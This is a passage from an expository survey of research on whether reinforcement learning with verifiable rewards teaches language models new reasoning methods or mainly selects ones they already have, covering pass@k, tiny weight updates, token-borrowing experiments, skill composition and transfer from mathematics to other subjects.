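Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another model judge the reasoning and counted an answer only if the judge approved. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But the judge may not have been checking the reasoning. When Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed a number in the middle of correct solutions, the same judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. It also accepted most wrong answers. This weakens the evidence that the trained model had overtaken its base model, though it doesn't show that the base model reached its correct answers through sound reasoning.

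A model can also score badly because it reaches the token limit before finishing. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their starting points on physics and mathematics and divided each change in score into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems, minus those the trained model no longer solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up on rereading or resampling. The starting models had already learned from the long solutions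 of stronger models, so some of their methods probably came from that training rather than from pretraining.

Higher reliability can still make a large difference. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the solution in 0.6% of attempts and has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 60% of attempts. The base model could probably already solve the problem as measured by pass@256, but few people would say that it knew how.

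### An update of 26 bytes

The size of the change that training makes is a separate clue. If reinforcement learning taught a long new procedure, the update to the weights would need room to store it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that still works, using a method called TinyLoRA:

1. Factor each weight matrix *W* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which ranks the directions in which the matrix acts by their strength, and keep the two strongest.
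2. Leave *W* frozen and add a correction that recombines those two directions: *W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ*RV*ᵀ, where *R* is a 2 × 2 matrix.
3. Build *R* from fixed random matrices *P_i*, so that *R* = Σ *v_i* *P_i*, and train only the numbers *v_i*.
4. Make many weight matrices share the same *v_i*.

Step 4 can reduce the count of trained numbers for the whole network to one. Without it, a model with 80 layers and seven matrices per layer would need at least 560.

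Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, with GRPO. On the school problems of GSM8K, an update of 13 numbers raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Each number takes two bytes, so the smaller update fits in 26 bytes. They also trained on harder problems and tested the model on six sets:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
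|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers captured about two-thirds of the average gain from training every weight, and 196 captured 87%.

The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in one setup and 88% in the other. The researchers measured the first figure themselves and took the second, along with the results for full training, from an earlier study. This 12-point difference is almost as large as the 15 points gained in the first setup, and an update of the same size adds less than four points in the second. Much of the headline gain on GSM8K may therefore depend on how the researchers ran the test. The harder sets are better evidence, though their baselines also come from the same earlier study.

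Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so training fits the wording as well as the method. A reward depends only on whether the answer was right, and the effects of features unrelated to success tend to cancel out over many attempts.

### What 208 bits can describe

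A right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. If the model is right 90% of the time, each mark supplies about 0.47 bits. The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it produced 90,000 marks and at most 90,000 bits of feedback. The update could keep at most 208 of those bits, because it consisted of thirteen 16-bit numbers.

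An update this small cannot store the answers to the training problems, since even one bit per problem would take 36 times the space. The update must therefore help with many problems at once. The error bound from the discussion of simplicity, with *K* = 208, *n* = 7,500 and 99% confidence, implies that the model should do at most about 10 points worse on new problems from the same source than on its training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees of this kind. These guarantees assume that the model had not seen the training problems before.

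But 208 bits is the length of the change given the pretrained model, whose own weights take up about 122 billion bits. We can infer almost nothing from it about the method's Kolmogorov complexity, which includes everything needed to carry out the method from scratch. The update may select a method the model already has, as the four-bit label selected a 20-bit part from a library.

The 13 numbers only set the strengths of random changes that the researchers fixed in advance. That is a very awkward way to encode a new procedure, although 208 bits are enough for some useful programs. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

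In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) show that the size of an update depends on the model receiving it. They fine-tuned several models on the same worked solutions and compressed each update as far as possible while keeping 90% of the gain. The same data needed different numbers of bits in different models, and the data that needed the most bits in one model did not always need the most in another. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions paired with the right final answers but with reasoning taken from other questions. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the update raised accuracy to 82.9%, so the model evidently did not need sound worked solutions to improve on this test.

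Finding a small update can also take relatively few graded attempts. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) searched for one to four TinyLoRA numbers without gradients, by trying values and fitting a statistical model to the scores. When they scored each model's most likely answer, their search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 graded attempts on average, while GRPO used 101,000. Two thousand grades carry at most 2,000 bits, which is very little information for finding a new method but a reasonable amount for choosing among methods already in the weights.

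As an extreme case, Yang cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on one problem produced most of the gain from a full dataset. The model can attempt the problem thousands of times, but it is graded only on that problem, which can hardly teach the algebra, geometry and counting that the other problems require. Yang also cites experiments in which spurious rewards produced much of the usual gain. A reward unrelated to correctness carries no information about which method works, so any improvement must draw on tendencies the model already had.

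### Borrowing a few tokens

Researchers have also looked for the gain in the text that the models write. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base side by side with a version of it that they had trained by GRPO. At each position they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and everywhere else the base model chose as usual. They tested this on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, along with simpler changes to the base model:

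| What wrote the solution | Solved in one attempt (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7 | 51 |
| Base model, borrowing the trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100 |

The researchers borrowed about 4% of tokens from the trained model. Its usual first word, "Alright", produced more than a third of the gain by itself. The word contains no mathematics, so it must have led the base model to use a method it already had.

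The later tokens contributed more, and they are harder to explain as a change of style. In one solution, the base model added 404 and 405, and a borrowed "Wait" led it to check whether it had counted anything twice. The base model could evidently check its work when prompted. But when Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" into its text at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model had learned *when* to check, and whether that counts as selecting a method or learning one depends on how much of the method consists of knowing when to use it.

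A small share of borrowed tokens can also give the base model a lot of help. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the researchers counted 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, about 240 per solution. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. But each token becomes part of what the base model reads next, so one early change can redirect everything after it. Solutions with borrowed tokens were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Success with this much help doesn't show that the base model already knew how to solve the problems.

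The 90.5% figure is also less surprising because the two models preferred the same token at the other 96% of positions, so the combined text was bound to resemble the trained model's. The more informative comparison is with the third row of the table, where the base model's own top choices at the points of disagreement recovered much less. Power sampling, which makes the base model favour its most likely answers more strongly, gave no consistent gain on AIME either. The trained model's choices contained something missing from the base model's own preferences.

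With 256 attempts at each problem, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone and 61.6% for the base model alone, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training had apparently improved many of the model's individual choices but also made its solutions too alike. Pass@k measures both effects together, so it can hide the improvement in individual choices.

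### Matching the gain without reinforcement learning

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning as *sparse policy selection*, in which training changes the model's choice of token at only a few uncertain points. In four pairs of base and trained models, the two models' top tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions. The base model was much less certain at these positions than elsewhere, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five. The paper also reports that substituting the trained model's tokens at these positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result was guaranteed, because always taking the most likely token reconstructed the trained model's own answer.

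Their stronger evidence is ReasonMaxxer, a training method that doesn't need a trained model to copy. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 problems, and the researchers keep 50 that it solves sometimes but not always. At the positions where the base model was most uncertain, they raise the probability of the tokens it chose in correct attempts and lower the probability of those it chose in incorrect ones. At all other positions, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

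ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2% for about $5. Two versions of the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. The result was similar on a 32-billion-parameter model, where ReasonMaxxer reached 44.0% and the better of the two reinforcement-learning versions reached 43.6%.

ReasonMaxxer is closer to reinforcement learning than its description suggests. It uses the same right-or-wrong marks and weights attempts by the same formula as GRPO, but it doesn't repeatedly make new attempts with the improved model. This makes it a good test of selection, since every token it reinforces comes from the base model. The 3,000 marks supply at most 3,000 bits, and they were enough to match most of what much longer training achieved on these tests. They would not be enough on problems the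 base model never solves, because the method discards those at the start.

### Familiar models and familiar problems

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models working on mathematics. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Meta's Llama to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They note that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining. If it had seen the test problems themselves, a tiny update could be helping it recall solutions, and the experiment would be weak evidence about methods. Zhang and colleagues removed copies of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their reinforcement-learning data, but they could not remove any copies from Qwen's pretraining data.

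Some results extend further. Borrowed tokens recovered 86.5% of the gain for a Llama model on MATH-500, and Yang's physics problems were mostly outside the models' reinforcement-learning data. But selection can do little for a model that has few good methods. ReasonMaxxer raised the average score of Mistral-7B, which is weak at mathematics, only from 5.6% to 8.9%.

Whether reinforcement learning can do more than select methods the model already has may also depend on how familiar the problems are. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest, and then continued training it with GRPO. The network's pass@k fell when the new data favoured the common digits. When the data favoured the rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then declined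 as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such decline. In language models, too, training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, and the hard problems did most to extend what the model could solve.

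## When reinforcement learning produces methods the model lacked

If reinforcement learning only selects among methods the model already has, it can't help with a problem the model never solves. To test whether training can get past this limit, researchers need problems that the starting model fails no matter how often it tries, and that take a form it can't have seen before.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a collection of programming problems called DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning can produce methods a model lacked. Their main experiment uses Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. The factories use two kinds of machine: *pullers*, which remove the first colour and route the robot according to that colour, and *painters*, which add a colour to the end of the tape.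 The researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles in it, so the model could not have memorised solutions in that language.

In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the family, it solved all 100.

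### Partial credit and the cost of the search

Whether training worked depended on the reward:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for programs that pass every test | No progress |
| In proportion to the share of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Partial credit first, then only for programs that pass every test | About 450 steps with under 1% fully correct, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

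Each training step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. If 0.01% of attempts succeed, training with a strict reward would have a success to reinforce about once every 13 steps. At 1%, it would have about eight per step. Partial credit raised the model's success rate towards the higher figure, and training could then switch to the strict reward.

Training with partial credit may have stalled because partial credit also rewards bad programs. A factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is the right answer without checking for the sequence, but it earns nothing under the strict reward.

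The reward therefore largely determined how much search was needed. Partial credit helps for the same reason that testing the two halves of a 40-bit program separately does, but the 450 steps before the jump still used about 346,000 attempts, and a run of 1,000 steps took three days on 16 H100 chips. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, although until then the model was failing even on its training puzzles. They saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model and on other problems.

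Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the researchers chose the right ones. After some basic puzzles, one model practised checking whether a whole tape fitted a pattern, and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them. The two kinds of practice were about equally difficult. The first model then mastered the sequence puzzles, while the second made little progress.

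### How new the method was

In one example published with the study, the model had to detect the sequence blue, red, red, red anywhere on the tape. Before training, it already proposed a finite-state machine, which tracks how much of the sequence it has read. But that machine rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, so it could find the sequence only at the start of the tape. After training, the model's machine returned to an earlier state after a wrong colour and kept checking.

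In this example, the model had already learned the main idea, which is in many computer science textbooks, but couldn't turn it into a working factory. Failing 128 times in a row therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a method. Training still did more than make an existing solution more frequent, since the model apparently never wrote a complete one beforehand. The model learned to turn a familiar idea into a working procedure in an unfamiliar language.

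### Transfer to harder, combined and different problems

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues had the same model write programs that predict the positions of balls bouncing inside polygons at a given time. They trained it on easy versions of six kinds of scene, such as a rotating container or several balls at once. The starting model solved some of these, so they used the strict reward throughout.

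| Test after training | Solved |
|---|---|
| New scenes of the same kinds and difficulty | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder scenes | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder scenes | 15–50% |
| Much harder scenes | Under 10% |
| New combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Scenes that call for a different kind of solution | Near 0% |

The new combinations are the most impressive result, because the starting model solved almost none of them. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that skills are easier to combine in code, since a programmer can often merge the parts that handle gravity and moving walls without a new idea. Combining skills seems to be harder in mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics problems, reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on two skills tested separately but usually failed when a problem required both. They also scored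 near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

The low score in the last row of the table is harder to interpret. Its scenes have special starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever, and the intended solution is to notice the repetition. But the laws of motion are the same, so an exact simulator should also handle these scenes. The score may partly reflect errors in the model's simulators or the different question format.

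### Learning to combine skills

Combining skills may itself be a general-purpose method. If a model could combine any of its skills, each new skill it learned would let it solve many new problems.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with invented functions that transform strings of characters. They first taught a model to predict the output of single functions. After reinforcement learning on combinations of functions, the model could work out combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. It also became better at combining skills in a different task without practicing combinations there, as long as it already had the separate skills. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these gains.

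The second task shows that the model can use the method on problems other than the ones it was trained on. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. They also argue that the pass@k evidence that reinforcement learning does not teach new skills comes from tasks where the base model was already fairly good, which leaves little for training to add.

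*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a case where the same approach failed. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a form of modular arithmetic. Although the model had the separate skills, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts did not improve it at all unless it had first imitated some worked examples with two parts. Yuan and colleagues used simple combinations, which a model can sometimes get right by itself, but these longer chains may have produced too few successes to learn from.

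### Expression trees

Skills can also be combined in ways other than chaining functions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target is 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the final operation at the top and the two smaller expressions it joins below. To solve a puzzle, a player must split it into parts.

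After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters attempted each new puzzle 32 times. They solved 94% to 98% of the new puzzles with four numbers, 68% to 75% of those with five, and 41% to 45% of those with six.

Longer puzzles might only require a model to repeat familiar steps, so the researchers also removed one form of solution, *A*/*B* + *C*, from the training data, along with every four-number solution built on it. The starting model could write such expressions but very rarely used them for the right puzzles. Without any practice on puzzles that called for these forms, the trained model learned when to use the three-number form, and later the four-number forms.

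Some ways of splitting were much harder than others. The table covers four-number solutions with a division at the top, and gives the share of correct answers among all the answers in which a model used each form:

| Numbers on each side of the division | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | (*A* + *B*) / (*C* − *D*) | 88% | 91% |
| Three and one | (*A* × *B* − *C*) / *D* | 77% | 83% |
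| One and three | *A* / (*B* − *C*/*D*) | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to a lack of lookahead. The model writes from left to right, so it commits to dividing *A* by something before it has written the complicated part. The larger model had less trouble with this form. Their models had learned to split puzzles, but how well they split them depended on the shape of the solution. A single all-purpose splitting procedure would presumably depend less on that shape.

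### Training on parts and on wholes

If combining is a separate skill, practicing the parts alone shouldn't teach it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on operations that programs perform on stored data, such as inserting a number into a list. Some models trained on single operations and others on sequences of operations, all for the same number of training steps.

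Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on both, and those models handled single operations about as well as models trained only on single operations. The gap between the two groups was widest on a task that requires merging separate results. Every model was nearly perfect at that task's single operations, but those trained only on single operations fell to almost zero on longer merging problems.

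The models trained on sequences also got more practice at the individual operations, because each sequence contains several. This extra practice can't explain the merging result, since all the models had already mastered those operations.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a task of *T* operations:

chance of failure ≤ *C* × (average error on single operations).

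*C* measures how well practice on single operations covers the situations that arise during a sequence, and it is never less than *T*. With perfectly matched practice, 30 operations and a 1% error rate on each, the bound on the chance of an error in the sequence is 30%. If the errors are independent, the actual chance is 26%. *C* is larger if earlier operations lead to situations that were rare in practice. Going from whole sequences to single operations is easier, because a model that completes whole sequences must usually get the first operation right. Merging is harder still because the model may have to choose among several possible next operations, a choice that never comes up in practice on single operations.

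Developers can apply this to ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) links existing problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. For example, if the first answer is *X* = 7 and the second problem contains a 1, it replaces the 1 with *Y* and adds that *Y* is 6 less than *X*. This makes easy problems useful again. In an ordinary run, a 4-billion-parameter model soon solved about 75% of its 12,000 training problems on every attempt, so it could no longer learn from those problems.

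With the same number of training problems, linked problems raised the model's average score on six tests from 28.1% to 30.3%. Gradually linking more problems together, up to three, raised it to 36.4%. These scores are averages per attempt, so the gain could come from greater reliability. The experiment is better evidence that linked problems are good training material than that the model learned new methods.

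### When a model stops using what it learned

A model can also learn a good method and then not use it on harder problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. For example, the function might replace each digit with its difference from the next one, wrapping around at the end, and the output might be 22. A solver can *derive* the inputs by noticing that the two digits must differ by 2, which gives 20, 31 and 42, or it can *enumerate* by checking 00, 01, 02 and so on.

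After reinforcement learning, the model scored about 91% on functions it had not seen, and it used derivation in 85% of its answers. Pang and Wang then made the task harder in four ways. When they asked for more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. Derivation fell below 50% with longer outputs, with longer outputs and more answers together, and with functions that change the length of the string. The length-changing functions were the largest shift, and accuracy on them was 6%. In most failures, the model tried one combination after another until it ran out of tokens.

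They then replaced half the training problems with one-to-one functions, where each output comes from exactly one input. An example is reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. These problems have only one answer, so they resemble the test less than the original ones did. Even so, derivation on the length-changing functions rose from 48% to 92%, and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two further pairs of runs gave similar results.

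Adding a second set of many-to-one functions gave the model as many different functions as the successful mixture, but brought no comparable improvement. This qualifies the argument that varied tasks lead to general methods, because the added tasks also have to favour the method over its alternatives.

### Bits gained per step

Pang and Wang explain the difference by how much each step narrows the search. If there are |*Y*| possible answers and |*Y*\*| correct ones, finding a correct answer requires

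*D* = log₂(|*Y*| / |*Y*\*|) bits of information.

For a one-to-one function of six digits, *D* = log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Deriving one digit rules out nine-tenths of the remaining possibilities and gains 3.3 bits, so six steps are enough. Trying and rejecting one complete string gains about 0.0000014 bits. A seventh digit adds one step to a derivation but multiplies the work of enumeration by ten, so enumeration can succeed on short problems and fail on slightly longer ones.

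The same idea helps explain how a reward for the final answer can teach a good way of reaching it. Let *p* be the model's chance of succeeding, given what it has written so far. A step that changes this chance from *p* to *p*′ gains log₂(*p*′/*p*) bits, so a rise from 5% to 40% gains three bits. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight, but over many attempts a step's average credit is proportional to *p*′ − *p*. Steps that rule out many wrong answers therefore tend to receive more credit. One-to-one functions strengthen this effect because there is only one correct answer, which guessing almost never finds.

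However, going from 50% to 100% receives 50 times as much credit as going from 1% to 2%, though both gain one bit. The measure is therefore a rough guide to what training will favour. It still led to the correct predictions that derivation would become more common when Pang and Wang cut the token limit from 8,000 to 5,000, and when they added restrictions on the digits.

### Where training succeeds and where it fails

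The successful runs all had some way to produce a first success, through partial credit, simple combinations or closely related practice. Partial credit wasn't enough in another Manufactoria family, where the factory has to put colours at the front of the tape. Painters can add colours only at the back, so the factory must move the whole tape around, one square at a time. The model's partial credit rose slightly and levelled off, and it never wrote a fully correct program. Perhaps no half-finished version of this method passes enough tests to guide the model towards it.

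Success also depended on the skills a model already had. Yuan and colleagues' model could combine skills in a second task only because it already had those skills. When He and colleagues gave their models tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as handling data in several dimensions, training on sequences helped only modestly. Reinforcement learning has built new procedures from skills a model already had, but none of these experiments shows it teaching a model the skills it lacks for a very different procedure.

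A model also needs the skill to carry out a method. When Pang and Wang used three one-to-one problems for every many-to-one problem, the model derived its answers more often than with an even mixture but got fewer right. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers.

The models showed a similar trade-off on ordinary mathematics. The model trained only on many-to-one functions did better on MATH-500, where long calculations matter more, and the one trained on the even mixture did better on the other five tests. The mixture raised the average over all six from 35.1% to 39.8%, but most of that gain came from nine extra correct answers on 100 contest problems.

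## Whether training on mathematics and code helps elsewhere

Most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses mathematics and code, so its wider value depends on how much of the improvement carries over to other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, attribute the popularity of mathematics to its clear problems and unambiguous answers, which a program can check instantly. Mathematics problems range from primary school to research level, so developers can choose ones that a model solves only some of the time, as GRPO requires. A solution may take dozens of steps that each depend on earlier ones, which favours a model that plans and checks its work over one that guesses.

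Few fields outside mathematics and code offer automatic checks on answers. No program can reliably mark a legal brief or a business plan, and human marking is slow and expensive. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a system called General-Reasoner that uses a model to verify answers in many fields. But models can be unreliable judges of reasoning, so developers who train mainly on mathematics are relying on the skills it teaches to transfer to other fields.

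### The same question about people

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that learning mathematics improves general reasoning in people. Psychologists have disputed this for more than a century. Schools used to justify teaching Latin and geometry by saying that hard subjects train the mind, and in 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged that idea with experiments. In one, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much more accurate. With other shapes and larger sizes, they improved only about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share specific elements.

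In 1924 Thorndike compared the progress of more than 8,000 high-school pupils on a test of reasoning and found that their choice of subjects made little difference. Pupils who took the hard subjects reasoned better mainly because better reasoners chose those subjects.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, examined whether training in chess, music or working memory improves distant skills. The benefits almost disappeared when the comparison group also did an engaging activity. By contrast, a 2019 meta-analysis by Ronny Scherer and colleagues found that learning to program had a moderate average benefit for other skills, including mathematics and reasoning.

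A language model practises on far more problems than any pupil, so these results don't settle what it can transfer. But a good comparison matters just as much for models, because training can raise a model's score just by teaching it to format its answers correctly.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. They used 12 tests in three groups of four: mathematics; other reasoning, such as programming, science and planning; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group *g*, they averaged the relative gain over the base model:

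Δ*R_g* = average of (*R*_model − *R*_base) / *R*_base,

where *R* is the score on one test. The *Transferability Index* divides this by the gain in mathematics:

TI_*g* = 100 × Δ*R_g* / Δ*R*_math.

The index is 20 if a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its other scores by 10%, and it is negative if the mathematics scores rise while the others fall.

In Huan and colleagues' main comparison, the index for tasks that need little reasoning was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. These models also differed in size and training data, so the team ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. On tasks that need little reasoning, a copy that imitated a larger model's solutions scored −41, and a copy trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method,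 scored +29.

Imitation changed the model's writing much more than reinforcement learning did. When asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by imitation wrote 158 tokens that the base model ranked differently, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote 14 such tokens.

A single low starting score can dominate the index. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a planning test, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4%. That copy's published index for other reasoning is 80, but without ACPBench it would be about 15, compared with about 0 for the imitation-trained copy. Reinforcement learning still transfers better, but its advantage is much smaller than the published figure suggests. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without extended reasoning, had an index of 742 even though it got worse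 on two of the four tests. Its mathematics scores had improved so little that dividing by the improvement inflated the index.

### Repeating the experiment

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same collection of problems to train the same Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. The table gives percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

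| Test | Qwen3-14B, Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
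| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen's planning score rose by 12 points in the second experiment, compared with 55 in the first, mainly because its score before training was already 54.3%. Both teams started with the same model, so the different starting scores probably reflect how they ran the test.

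Gemma improved little at mathematics, so it had little improvement to transfer. Its scores also moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's on several tests, including one of using software tools, where Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Practice in programming apparently helped Qwen with mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems to its training data, with the same number of training steps, raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 33.1% to 46.2%.

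Imitation again hurt performance more than reinforcement learning on most tests, though it raised Qwen's science score further, to 56.1%. Some of the apparent harm may not be real, because both imitation-trained models scored exactly 0% on a test of recognising false statements, where guessing would get about half right. They probably failed to answer in the required form.

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues suppose that a model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model favour strategies that worked in training, and this preference spreads to problems the model represents in a similar way. In a simplified version of their theory, the model carries out every strategy perfectly, and its chance of solving a new problem after training is

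P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured),

where P is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy of that kind. Suppose the base model uses strategies A, B and C in 20%, 30% and 50% of its attempts, and training favours A and B. If only A solves the new problem, the chance of success doubles from 20% to 40%. If only C solves it, the chance falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore help one subject and harm another without giving the model a new strategy.

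Selection could also explain gains that look like new abilities. After training on mathematics, Qwen solved 51% of problems in a planning task called BoxNet at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 34%. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 87%.

Cheng and colleagues also had each model answer 240 questions 16 times each and compared the strategies the models used. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy the base model had not used on that question. But a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so many of these strategies may not have been new.

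### Longer answers

Training on mathematics often makes models write longer answers, which gives them more computation to use on any subject. Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of training on mathematics and related subjects:

| Training | General reasoning tests that improved |
|---|---|
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | 6 of 8 for one model, 4 of 8 for another |
| Imitating answers to mathematics, science and engineering questions | 4 of 8 |
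| Imitating short solutions | 2 of 8 for each of two models |
| Imitating long solutions with self-checking (LIMO) | 6 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning from base models | 3 or 4 of 4 |

The methods used different starting models and tests, so the counts are only roughly comparable. LIMO trained on just 817 mathematics problems. Its score on LogiQA, a logic test, rose from 65.4% to 73.1%, and its average answer grew from 414 to 2,303 tokens.

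A similar model, s1.1, trained on 1,000 long solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, and scored 73.9%. Zhou and colleagues had another model shorten those solutions to about 419 tokens and repeated the training. The resulting model scored 59.6%, which was worse than before either round of training. The questions were the same, so practising mathematics was not enough to produce the gain. But the shortened solutions probably also lost much of the checking and backtracking, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of those methods from the benefit of writing more.

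The reinforcement learning results show that longer answers don't explain all of the improvement. Qwen2.5-32B improved from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA with answers of almost the same length, and from 79.7% to 92.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with shorter answers. However, this was a base model that had not yet learned to answer questions in a set format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

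### Learning the answer format

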